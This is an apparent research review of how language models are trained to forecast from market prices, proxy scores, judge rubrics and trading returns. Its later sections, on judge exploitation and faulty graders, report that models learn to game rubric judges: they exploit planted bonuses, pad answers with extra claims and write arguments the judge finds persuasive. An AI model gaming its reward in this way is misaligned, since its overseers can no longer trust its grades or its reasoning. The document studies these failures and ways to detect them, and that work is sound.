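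All of these scores measure agreement with prices. They do not show whether the trained models predict events better than Claude does.

### How accurate prices are

The case for training on prices depends first on prices being good estimates of the true chance. Levy defends this with the efficient market hypothesis, but prediction markets have measurable biases. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared prices with outcomes in 353 million trades on Polymarket and Kalshi, another prediction market. On Kalshi, political prices were too close to 50%, so a contract at 70 cents a week before settlement had about an 83% chance of paying out. Polymarket's political prices had the same bias. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days before settlement, and overall a weather contract at 75 cents paid out about 69% of the time.

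A developer can correct prices before training on them. Le fits the equation

logit(true chance) = a + b × logit(price),

where logit(x) is ln[x/(1 − x)]. A slope b above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and for political contracts a week ahead it was 1.83. But estimating the slope takes many outcomes, and Le attributes about half of the variation in slopes to estimation noise.

The bias for unlikely events is harder to measure because estimates depend on how the data are averaged. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) found that, across 588 million Polymarket trades, purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, which suggests that such contracts are overpriced. Weighting every contract equally reduced the loss to 6.3 cents, and grouping related contracts by event and weighting every event equally turned it into a gain of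 4.1 cents. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) points out that studies that pool different price ranges and time horizons can also miss errors that cancel out in the average.

The political bias matters much more when the reward is based on squared error. Learning to predict 5% when the true chance is 4% adds 0.0001 to a model's expected Brier score, while learning to predict 70% when the true chance is 83% adds 0.017.

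Prices are least reliable in markets with few traders. Half of the Kalshi markets in Le's data had 47 trades or fewer. On Manifold, a market without any bets shows the opening probability set by its creator, which is 50% by default (*Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, 2026). A model rewarded for matching such prices would learn to predict 50% on questions nobody had bet on. Lee and colleagues suggest giving thin markets less weight in training. Levy avoided the problem by using the busiest markets, but that leaves fewer questions to learn from. Heavy trading does not guarantee reliable prices either. Le found that large political trades on Kalshi took place at prices even more compressed toward 50% than those of small trades.

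### When a price is a better teacher than an outcome

The second premise, that a price is less noisy than a single outcome, is clearly right. Suppose a kind of political event happens 83% of the time, and its market price averages 70% with a standard deviation of five points. A single outcome is typically about 38 points away from the true chance, and a single price is about 14 points away.

The price's advantage over outcomes doesn't last, because its 13-point bias never averages out. The earlier formula, (s² − t²)/b², gives (0.141 − 0.0025)/0.0169, so outcomes catch up after about eight cases. With a five-point bias, they would take about 55. A price is therefore most useful for rare kinds of events.

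The third premise is that learning to match prices teaches a model to forecast. It can teach the model how much weight traders give to different kinds of evidence. But if the price is 60% and the model finds evidence traders missed that puts the true chance at 75%, it earns a higher reward for answering 60% than for answering 75%.

| Report | Expected squared error against the outcome | Squared error against the price |
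|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2100 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.1875 | 0.0225 |

The outcome reward favors the better forecast, but the price reward penalizes it. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend using prices together with outcomes, because a model trained only on prices will struggle to beat them.

This limit applies mainly to errors that markets share. If one market's price is five points too high by chance and a similar market's price is five points too low, a model trained on both can predict a value between them and be more accurate than either. But if all prices in political markets are too close to 50%, the model will learn the same bias.

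### Combining prices with outcomes

According to Lee and colleagues, Halawi and colleagues combined market prices with outcomes by accepting a range of forecasts. They treated a forecast as correct if it lay between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% counted.

In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) used a weighted average to train a model that predicts whether company takeovers will go through. Share prices imply a probability that a takeover will succeed. Suppose the buyer offers $50 a share, the shares would fall to $30 if the deal failed, and they now trade at $48. The implied probability of success is (48 − 30)/(50 − 30), or 90%.

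The training target was a weighted average of the outcome and the probability implied by the share price. The price's weight was 30% when the deal was announced and fell to zero as the deal neared its end. If the deal above later collapsed, the first day's target probability of failure would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 100% = 73%. This still teaches the model that the deal was riskier than investors thought, but not that failure was certain.

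Jajal and colleagues tested the model on 404 later deals. The Brier scores below give completed and failed deals equal total weight, although about 84% of deals were completed.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Probability implied by the share price | 0.229 |
| The same, recalibrated on earlier deals | 0.199 |
| Model trained without prices in the target | 0.181 |
| Model trained on the weighted average | 0.151 |

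A model can therefore learn from prices and still beat them. Including prices improved the model's calibration but not its ability to tell risky deals from safe ones. The model also learned from explanations that another model had written with hindsight, and its score worsened to 0.183 without them. It learned by imitating target forecasts rather than through reinforcement learning, so the benefit may differ in a system like Levy's.

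Lee and colleagues also discuss scoring a forecast against a later price, which is less noisy than the outcome. Suppose the price is 60% today and equally likely to be 80% or 40% in a month. The later price then has a variance of 0.04, one-sixth of the outcome's 0.24. Scoring against the later price also rewards a model for predicting how the market will move. If the model forecasts 75% today and the price rises to 80%, its squared error is 0.0025, compared with 0.04 for copying today's price. In Lee and colleagues' simulation, later prices were sometimes a better target than either the current price or the outcome. Jajal and colleagues used prices from seven days after the forecast date, mainly to avoid erratic trading just after an announcement.

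### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

A price pools the judgments of many people, so rewarding agreement with it is much like grading reasoning. Unlike graders, traders lose money when they are wrong, which gives them a reason to correct one another.

Forecasters can also be scored against pooled forecasts without a market, a method called proxy scoring. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, replace the outcome in the Brier score with an estimate of the event's probability, the proxy. For a report y and a proxy z, the expected penalty is

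(y − average of z)² + variance of z.

The forecaster cannot change the second term, so the best report is the proxy's average value. Honest reporting is therefore the best strategy only if the proxy is unbiased.

The simple average of a group's forecasts is usually too close to 50%, because each person has only part of the evidence. Suppose a coin is equally likely to favor heads or tails, landing on its favored side 80% of the time. Two people each flip it once in private, and both see heads. Each should put the chance of heads on the next flip at 68%, but someone who knew about both flips would say 76%. Witkowski and colleagues therefore made the average more extreme with the formula

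z = x²/[x² + (1 − x)²],

where x is the average forecast. An average of 60% becomes 69%.

They tested this on forecasts from a geopolitical tournament by trying to identify the better forecaster in each of 210 pairs who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. Proxy scores did slightly better than outcomes with up to four questions, and outcomes did better with five or more. With 30 questions, they estimate that proxy scores identified the better forecaster 73% of the time, compared with 82% for outcomes. The low crossover fits the calculation for political prices, although comparing people is a different task from training a model. The test also could not show how people would behave if proxy scores determined their pay.

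*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a related method, surrogate scoring, which treats the group's view as an imperfect report of the outcome. The method estimates how often that report is wrong and adjusts the scores to compensate.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested whether people make good forecasts when their reward depends on other people's forecasts. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and asked them to forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy. The second group used reciprocal scoring, competing for prizes based on how closely they predicted the forecasts of a separate panel of proven forecasters. The third, a control group, entered a prize draw that didn't depend on their answers.

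| Reward | Median error, best single estimate | Median error, full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Errors are in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so lower is better. For single estimates, rewarding closeness to the panel worked as well as rewarding accuracy, and for the full range it worked slightly but significantly worse. Both did better than the random draw. However, the participants answered only once and received no feedback, so the study shows that such a reward motivates people but doesn't test whether they would learn from it over time.

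The method is most useful when the outcome will never be known. Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen strong forecasters how many US deaths 13 COVID-19 policies would prevent. Nobody can observe what would have happened under policies that governments did not adopt. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose the same approach for risks to humanity's survival.

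### The risk of herding

A reward for agreement can lead forecasters to agree on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people who each win a prize if they all give the same forecast of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all research the question and say 500 million, or all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero. In each case, anyone who gave a different answer from the other two would lose the prize. If everyone knows that at least one of them will do the research regardless, the others can win only by doing it too.

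Even diligent forecasters have a reason to ignore what only they know. For example, someone who finds an important article in an obscure language should leave it out of their forecast if the other group is unlikely to see it. To reduce this problem, Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Large teams help less when the forecasters are copies of one language model, because the copies tend to miss the same things.

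*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) reduces the problem by scoring people against someone better informed. Forecasters report one after another and see all earlier reports. After each report, the market may close at random. Most forecasters are paid according to how much closer they moved the forecast to the final one, while the last few receive a flat fee. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so a group that always gives the same answer makes no money.

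Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs and have separate pieces of evidence. Language models often violate the last assumption. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that in simulated markets, ten language-model traders were all right or all wrong far more often than independent traders would be. If each pair of traders had an error correlation of 0.5, ten of them would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent forecasters.

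If many traders use models trained to match earlier market prices, new prices will contain less independent evidence, and models trained on those prices will learn the same errors. Agreement between models and markets would then rise even if forecasts became less accurate, so developers would need to check some forecasts against outcomes to notice the decline.

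## Forecasting models trained on graded reasoning alone

A judge model can grade the reasoning behind any forecast as soon as the forecast is made. A prediction market can supply a reward only for questions that people bet on, and its price does not show which step of an argument went wrong. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used a judge's grades to train a model called DeepForecaster, with no outcomes in its rewards.

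DeepForecaster starts from Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and searches the web in stages. At the end of each stage, it updates a notebook with its current probabilities, the evidence so far, a summary of its searches and what to look up next. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the model continues with only the question and the notebook. This leaves room for a long search and divides the attempt into parts that a judge can grade one at a time.

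The model first learned to imitate 4,730 stages from example attempts at 1,646 questions. The judge model, GLM-5.2, had already removed attempts with made-up or contradicted claims, whether or not the forecast came true. The model then trained with reinforcement learning on 680 more questions, with GLM-5.2 grading every stage. These questions resolved only after training, so the judge could not have known the results.

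### A rubric with fifteen criteria

The rubric has five parts with three criteria each, and the judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points per criterion. The scores in the last column are an invented example.

| Part | What the judge checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Looks for facts that could change the forecast, covers the main open points, stops when results repeat | 2 + 1 + 1 |
| Evidence | Uses reliable, current sources and doesn't count copies of one report as separate evidence | 1 + 1 + 0 |
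| Inference | Separates facts from assumptions, considers the main alternative, explains how the event could come about | 2 + 1 + 1 |
| Probability | Gives probabilities that fit the evidence and changes them in proportion to what is new | 1 + 1 + 1 |
| History | Keeps an accurate notebook that includes conflicting evidence and useful next steps | 2 + 2 + 1 |

The reward is the total divided by the maximum, which here is 18/30 = 0.6. If a part does not apply, the judge leaves it out and averages the rest. A stage gets −1 instead if the judge finds a serious violation, such as a fabricated fact, a distorted notebook, a switch to a different event or date, leaked knowledge of the outcome, or invalid probabilities.

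Because the penalty is large, the judge doesn't need to catch every fabrication. If a made-up quotation would raise a stage's score from 0.6 to 0.8, including it raises the expected score only if the judge catches fewer than 11% of such quotations, since 0.89 × 0.8 − 0.11 × 1 is about 0.6. The large penalty also makes false alarms harmful. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of honest stages worth 0.6 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.35, which could easily exceed the real differences between stages.

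GLM-5.2's instructions forbid it to make its own forecast or to reward length, self-praise or the rubric's vocabulary. They allow the forecaster to start from market odds, and one criterion lists a market price among the acceptable anchors for a probability. So although DeepForecaster is trained without outcomes, its training still draws on traders' judgment.

### What the training achieved

Chai and colleagues tested the models on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and on 126 Polymarket questions, most of which resolved within a few days. They trained one version with PPO and another with GRPO.

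| Forecaster | Brier score, ForecastBench | Brier score, Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 before training | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| With the notebook, still untrained | not tested | 0.193 |
| After imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| After rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) | 0.199 | 0.153 |
| Market prices | not tested | 0.134 |

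On the Polymarket questions, most of the improvement came before the rubric training. The notebook and the imitation step lowered the score by 0.059, and rubric training with PPO lowered it by another 0.015. If the forecasts before and after PPO typically differ by 15 percentage points, the standard error of the score difference on 126 questions is about 0.01, so a drop of 0.015 is weak evidence that PPO helped. The gap of 0.041 on ForecastBench would be more than five standard errors if the questions were independent, but the outcomes of some, such as those about temperatures at weather stations, are probably correlated.

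Rubric training with PPO improved the model's probabilities but barely changed how often it favored the correct outcome. The model was on the right side of 50% for 98 Polymarket questions before this step and 97 after it. Its confident forecasts became more reliable, and all 26 of those above 90% confidence were right. A forecaster with a true success rate of 95% would get all 26 right about a quarter of the time. Rescaling the earlier model's probabilities might have achieved part of the gain, but Chai and colleagues do not report that comparison.

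The trained model also did better than its judge, GLM-5.2, which scored 0.174 on the Polymarket questions. The comparison is not quite fair because GLM-5.2 worked without the notebook, but it suggests that a model can learn to forecast better than the judge that grades it.

None of the forecasters beat the market, although they could look up its prices. One question was whether a television episode would include the word "leprechaun". The GRPO version started at 4%, found that a main character was half leprechaun and that the market price was high, and raised its forecast to 95%. The word did come up, but a reader can't tell how much of the forecast came from research and how much from the price.

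### One grade per attempt

Chai and colleagues also trained Qwen3.6 without the notebook, giving one rubric score to each whole attempt. With PPO, this made the model worse on the Polymarket questions. It got 82 right instead of 88, and its Brier score rose from 0.221 to about 0.238. Its performance on ForecastBench hardly changed.

They take this as evidence that a rubric works better when it grades each stage. A single score for a long attempt does give a good search and a bad inference the same credit. However, the models in this test had also skipped the imitation step, so the grading was not the only difference. With GRPO, one grade per attempt worked almost as well as one per stage. The Brier scores were 0.179 against 0.176 on ForecastBench and about 0.162 against 0.160 on Polymarket. The failure may therefore be due more to PPO, which has to train a second model to predict the score,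 than to grading whole attempts.

### The missing comparison with outcomes

Chai and colleagues justify the rubric by arguing that outcomes are a slow and noisy reward, but they report no model trained on outcomes. The study therefore shows that training on graded reasoning can improve a model, but not that it works better than training on outcomes.

The comparison would have been easy to run. The synthetic training questions resolved within three to seven days, so the team could soon have scored forecasts on them with the Brier score and trained a second model from the same starting point. The 680 outcomes would have been enough to teach a model something. By the earlier formula, 16p(1 − p)/d², 680 independent questions are enough to detect a general bias of about 8 percentage points in either direction, even when events have a 50% chance. Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet on the outcomes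 of 1,028 events, but its results can't replace the missing comparison because they are on different questions and a different scale.

### Do reasoning errors make forecasts worse?

To justify grading the reasoning, Chai and colleagues examined 150 attempts by leading models at 30 live Polymarket questions. They looked for errors such as overstated evidence, illogical arguments and unsupported probability changes, and checked them by hand. The models picked the right outcome about as often in attempts with an error as in attempts without one. The researchers conclude that faulty reasoning cannot be detected from outcomes.

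That can only be true in the short run, because an error that makes forecasts less accurate must lower the average score over enough questions. If it never does, it doesn't harm accuracy, though it may still mislead someone who relies on the explanation. The finding fits either view, because 30 questions are too few to tell them apart. If half the attempts contained an error and about 75% of all attempts were right, the difference between the halves would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points even with 150 independent outcomes. If attempts at the same question mostly shared the same errors and answer, the standard error would be closer to 16 points.

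Counting right and wrong calls also misses overconfidence. A model that overstates its evidence and reports 95% when the true chance is 70% still picks the more likely outcome, but its expected Brier score is 0.0625 worse. This would fit the training results, in which the PPO version's probabilities improved while the number of right calls stayed the same.

Researchers could get better data by taking attempts that contain an error, correcting only that error, letting the model finish again, and comparing the Brier scores of the two forecasts. Comparing forecasts on the same question matters because a careless argument about an easy question usually still reaches the right answer. If the error moves the forecast 14 points away from the truth, about 120 independent questions would be enough to detect the harm, assuming events about as uncertain as those in the Polymarket test. Detecting the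 harm from a 5-point error would take almost 1,000 questions.

### Grading reasoning against later events

Other researchers check reasoning against what happened next. For each of 345 resolved questions, *WorldReasoner* uses software to collect articles published up to the resolution and draw a diagram of the events that led to the outcome. The forecaster sees only articles from before the forecast date. *WorldReasoner* scores the forecast's accuracy separately from the reasoning. The reasoning gets one score for the share of the forecaster's sources that are also in the software's collection, and another for the share of the five most important events that the forecaster includes in its own diagram.

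These grades are only loosely related to being right.

| Set-up | Grade | Correct forecasts | Wrong forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram without search | Key events found | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Search only | Relevant sources | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Search and diagram | Relevant sources | 62.6% | 48.0% |
| Search and diagram | Key events found | 10.8% | 8.0% |

Search access raised accuracy from 58.7% to 68.8%. Asking for a diagram in addition to search lowered it to 64.4%, even though these diagrams showed more of the key events than those drawn without search. Rewarding this visible kind of reasoning could therefore make forecasts worse even if it makes explanations fuller.

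The reference diagrams are also unreliable, so a forecaster can lose points for failing to mention something that never happened. Human reviewers checked 492 of the diagrams' events and accepted 68%. They rejected 23% for factual errors, such as a wrong date, a source that did not support the claim, or an event they could not confirm at all.

*FinanceHarness* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to investment research. Its benchmark, FinanceGym, has 400 questions of the kind a stock analyst might study, each with a cutoff date. The model writes a report using only articles from before that date, and a judge model scores it on each criterion from 0 (not addressed) to 4 (fully supported). Some criteria concern facts available before the cutoff, and others concern developments after it.

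Leading models did far better on earlier facts than on later developments. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 50.1% of the points for earlier facts but 9.9% for later developments, while Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 46.8% and 12.8%. Across the 18 systems in the main results, the two scores correlate at about 0.6, which falls to 0.4 without the two weakest systems. Systems that research more thoroughly tend to show more foresight, but a grade for one is only a rough guide to the other.

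FinanceGym's score for later developments is not a proper scoring rule, because reports don't have to state probabilities. A report gains points for anticipating what happened and loses none for failed predictions, so a model could do well by listing many possibilities. The judge also sees evidence from after the cutoff, which could produce outcome bias even on the criteria about earlier facts.

| | DeepForecaster's rubric | WorldReasoner | FinanceGym |
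|---|---|---|---|
| What the grader examines | Each stage of the search and argument | Sources and events | Claims in a report |
| Uses later events | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scores probabilities against outcomes | No | Yes, separately | No |
| Likely way to game it | Write what the judge finds persuasive | Name every event that might matter | List many possible developments |

DeepForecaster's rubric has an advantage for training because it is outcome-blind. WorldReasoner is more useful for diagnosis because it can distinguish a forecaster who missed the evidence from one who found it but drew the wrong conclusion. Xiao and colleagues trained a model on 172 questions. Machine-written criteria made up 60% of the reward, and a judge's grade for coherence, sourcing and research process made up the rest. The overall score rose from 32.4% to 32.8%, well within the margin of error.

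### The assumption behind the variance theorem

Chai and colleagues also prove that grading each stage can make learning less noisy. Let V be the final reward that a model can expect at a given moment, averaged over everything that could still happen. An ideal rubric would score a stage by how much it changed this expectation:

r = V after the stage − V before the stage.

The theorem states that training on r gives the same average update as training on the final reward R. It also gives the saving in variance for one stage, which is

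average of ‖z‖² × Var(R | everything up to the end of the stage),

where z measures how a change in the model's parameters would affect its choices in that stage. The ideal rubric removes the noise from whatever comes later, including the event itself.

For example, suppose the final reward is 1 minus the Brier score and a model currently puts an event at 50%. Its next search has an even chance of finding a document that would justify moving to either 80% or 20%. Without the document, the model stays at 50% and its expected reward is 0.75. With it, the expected reward is 0.84, so V before the search is halfway between, at 0.795. Finding the document therefore raises V by 0.045. An outcome reward, also measured from 0.795, would be +0.165 if the event goes the way the document suggests and −0.435 if it does not. The average is the same, 0.8 × 0.165 − 0.2 × 0.435 = 0.045, but the outcome reward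 for this useful search is negative one time in five.

The theorem's result depends on the rubric being calibrated, meaning that its scores equal the true changes in expected reward. DeepForecaster's scores instead add up points for good practice, and nobody fitted them to forecasting results. The theorem therefore shows that accurate scores of how much each step helps would train a model better than noisy outcomes would, but not that GLM-5.2 produces such scores.

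An extension allows for an imperfect rubric if its error is small compared with the noise it removes, but it compares only single updates. The rubric has to be more accurate the longer training lasts, as with the biased grader earlier.

Because the notebooks record a probability after each stage, Chai and colleagues could test calibration by checking whether stages with higher grades improved the Brier score more. They report only averages, which are mixed. On ForecastBench, the PPO version's score improved from 0.200 at its first notebook entry to 0.160 at its last. The GRPO version's confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, but its score worsened slightly from 0.176 to 0.183.

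### How models learn to exploit a judge

A rubric that starts out well calibrated may not stay that way, because training reinforces whatever raises the grade. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by planting known biases in a judge. The judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as particular words or self-praise. A small model trained on these rewards learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight tests. Its total reward kept rising while its score without the bonus stalled or fell.

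Training with a biased judge could leave the model worse than it was before. On a benchmark of health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge and 36.1 after training with the judge that favored self-praise.

Exploitation began after 68 to 478 training steps. It tended to start earlier when the favored feature already appeared more often in good answers, since training then reinforced both together. Forecasting has many such features. Good forecasts tend to cite sources and mention alternatives, so a judge that gives too much credit for either would probably be easy to exploit. DeepForecaster's training lasted only 136 steps. Steps are not equivalent across experiments, but good results after a short run don't show that the same rubric would still work in a longer one.

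Real judges make mistakes without any planted bias. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions and compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger models. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement or giving credit for a claim that the answer only implied.

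A better judge did not solve the whole problem, because the rubric was incomplete. In medicine, when the panel used the rubric, it preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of questions. When the panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and little went to errors it should avoid. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

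DeepForecaster's rubric partly protects against this by penalizing fabrication heavily and giving points for stopping a search that no longer helps. Even so, the PPO version wrote 14% more text per attempt than the model before rubric training, and the GRPO version 24% more. The extra reasoning may have been useful, but it may also be the effect seen in the forecasting tournament, where people judged on their reasoning wrote longer explanations.

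Using several judges helps only partly, because they can share the same errors. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model to solve school mathematics problems without step-by-step reasoning, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at 20%. When judges from three model families all had to agree, they still accepted 55% of the manufactured errors. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) similarly reports that the trained model inherited doubts its judges shared, and that combining the judges into a jury did not remove those doubts.

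Another remedy, described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to leave out some of the rubric's criteria at random at each training step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. The paper also proposes treating a growing gap between the training judge's grades and a stronger judge's grades as a warning sign. A constant gap may only mean that one judge is more lenient. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training starts.

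A judge can also fail by scoring answers too uniformly. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that if a judge gives every answer in a GRPO group the same score, its grades add nothing to the ranking. A forecasting model would therefore learn very little from a judge that gives nearly every competent forecast full marks.

### When a faulty grader reverses learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a condition under which errors in grading merely slow learning and a condition under which they reverse it. Suppose each answer is either good or bad and the grader either approves or rejects it. Define

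J = share of good answers approved − share of bad answers approved.

If p is the model's current share of bad answers, GRPO changes it at a rate of about

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the grades. Everything except J is positive, so J alone determines the direction. If J is above zero, bad answers become rarer. If it is zero, the model drifts without improving, and if it is negative, bad answers take over. A J of 0.5 instead of 1 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

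They tested this on programming problems by randomly reversing some of the correct grades. The model solved about 12.8% of the problems before training.

| Good answers approved | Bad answers approved | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

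The model improved even with a grader that rejected 70% of good answers, but training with a slightly misleading grader almost destroyed its ability. The theory predicts that every grader with a positive J eventually leads to the same result. The experiment stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to confirm this.

In forecasting, a good answer might be defined as a soundly argued forecast. J would then be positive if the judge approved sound arguments more often than unsound ones. A positive J may not be enough to make training safe, however, because the tests used random errors and a judge's errors follow patterns. Suppose a judge approves 80% of sound arguments, 30% of ordinary unsound ones, and 95% of a very persuasive kind that makes up 15% of the unsound arguments. It then approves about 40% of all unsound arguments, so J is 0.4 and training seems safe. But the very persuasive kind earns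 the highest average reward, so training makes it more common. As its share grows, the judge's approval rate for unsound arguments rises toward 95%, and J falls toward −0.15.

Zhou's results show this kind of decline. When 20% of answers were right and the judge accepted 72%, it must have accepted at least 65% of the wrong answers, so J was at most 0.35. Once it accepted 94%, by the same calculation, it must have accepted at least 92.5% of the wrong answers, so J was at most 0.075. Rad and colleagues note that error rates can change in this way as the model adapts, but they leave experiments on this to future work.

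If a model is instead rewarded for correct calls on a stock with a 52% chance of rising, it gets the reward 52% of the time for saying "up" and 48% of the time for saying "down". J is then only 0.04, so learning is about 25 times slower than with a perfect grader. But training cannot push J below zero, because even a persuasive argument cannot change how often the stock rises.

A developer who trains a model on graded reasoning can use outcomes to watch for a reversal without using them as rewards. If highly graded forecasts no longer get better Brier scores than low-graded ones on similar questions, the grades have stopped indicating accuracy. In the forecasting tournament, human grades and accuracy had a correlation of 0.27, which requires about 55 independent forecasts to detect at two standard errors. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 requires about 400, so the developer would need a steady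 supply of resolved questions to notice the decline in time.

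## Trade-R1: market returns adjusted by a reasoning grade

Developers who trust neither raw returns nor judge models can combine the two in one reward. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trade-R1* to train a model that picks Chinese stocks. They argue that a model trained on returns alone learns to buy whatever went up during the training period and then invents reasons for it. The reasoning grade is meant to reduce the reward for such trades.

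### From the day's news to a reward

The model, Qwen3-8B, has 8 billion parameters. For each trading day, it receives a long summary of news, prices and commentary, along with one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for troubled companies that are recovering. It explains its reasoning and picks a few stocks. The outcome part of the reward, r, is the return on those stocks over the next ten days, minus both the return on the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies and 0.3% for trading costs.

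The reasoning grade, s, comes from a judge model, Doubao-seed-1.8. Software finds the passages that mention the chosen stocks and keeps those most relevant to the model's answer. The judge reads these passages and gives three scores from 0 to 1, which measure whether

- the evidence supports the reasoning,
- the decision follows from the reasoning, and
- the decision fits the evidence.

The grade s is their average. Selecting passages first cuts the text the judge reads by about two-thirds. It also raised the trained model's return in the Chinese test to 37.8%, from 26.5% with a judge that read the whole summary. The untrained model earned 32.6%, so training with the whole-summary judge lowered returns.

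*Trade-R1* tests two rewards. The first adds the grade to the return:

r + 2s.

The second scales the return by the grade:

- r × (0.5 + s) for a gain, and
- r × (2 − s) for a loss.

Good arguments increase the reward for a gain and reduce the penalty for a loss. The table shows the rewards for a gain or loss of 5 percentage points and includes a third formula, which multiplies r by s.

| Grade | r × s, gain / loss | r + 2s, gain / loss | Scaled reward, gain / loss |
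|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 / −1 | 5.4 / −4.6 | 3.5 / −9 |
| 1.0 | 5 / −5 | 7 / −3 | 7.5 / −5 |

Simply multiplying the return by the grade fails because a losing trade gets a better reward when the argument for it is bad (−1 instead of −5). When Sun and colleagues tried it, the average grade was 0.71 on profitable trades and 0.58 on losing ones. The model writes its argument before the result is known, so it can't lower the grade in response to a loss, but training can reinforce poor arguments in situations that resemble earlier losses. Part of the gap may also exist because poor arguments lead to more losses. With the scaled reward, the average grade on losing trades was 0.97.

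Multiplying r by s also does little to encourage better reasoning. Raising s by 0.1 adds 0.1 × r to the reward, and r averages close to zero in a market that is hard to beat. The same improvement adds 0.1 times the size of the price move under the scaled reward, whether the move was a gain or a loss, and always adds 0.2 under r + 2s.

That 0.2 is large compared with the likely gains from stock picking. If r is in percentage points, it equals an extra 0.2% every ten trading days, or about 5% a year, which very few fund managers achieve. A model can therefore raise its reward much more easily by writing arguments that get higher grades than by finding better stocks.

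The grade can also change which stock the model picks. Suppose one stock has an expected excess return of 1% and supports an argument graded 0.9, while another has an expected excess return of 1.5% but only supports an argument graded 0.6. Under r + 2s, the expected reward is 2.8 for the first and 2.7 for the second, so a model maximizing reward would pick the stock with the lower expected return. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem when they added a format reward to AlphaBet's Brier score, because a model can earn full marks for format with any forecast, which leaves the best forecast unchanged.

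### Returns in China and the United States

Sun and colleagues trained the models on Chinese news from July 2024 to June 2025 and tested them on both markets from July to October 2025. The table gives means and standard deviations, with each return averaged over five runs.

| Training reward | Return, China | Grade, China | Return, US | Grade, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 32.6% ± 2.6 | 0.90 ± 0.17 | 16.9% ± 4.0 | 0.77 ± 0.28 |
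| Return only | 37.6% ± 1.8 | 0.44 ± 0.35 | 12.6% ± 1.2 | 0.66 ± 0.35 |
| r + 2s | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 0.96 ± 0.10 | 11.4% ± 2.8 | 0.76 ± 0.31 |
| Scaled reward | 37.8% ± 1.7 | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 15.3% ± 4.3 | 0.78 ± 0.31 |
| Market index | 17.9% | – | 10.4% | – |

In the Chinese results, training on returns alone halved the reasoning grade, and adding the grade to the reward prevented this without visibly reducing returns. Hybrid accountability had a similar effect on people in the forecasting tournament.

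Sun and colleagues also conclude that the scaled reward generalizes better to a new market, but the evidence is weak. In the US, it beat return-only training by 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.0. The untrained model did better than all three trained ones, as did Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which earned between 18.4% and 21.3%. At best, the scaled reward reduced how much training on Chinese stocks hurt the model's US results.

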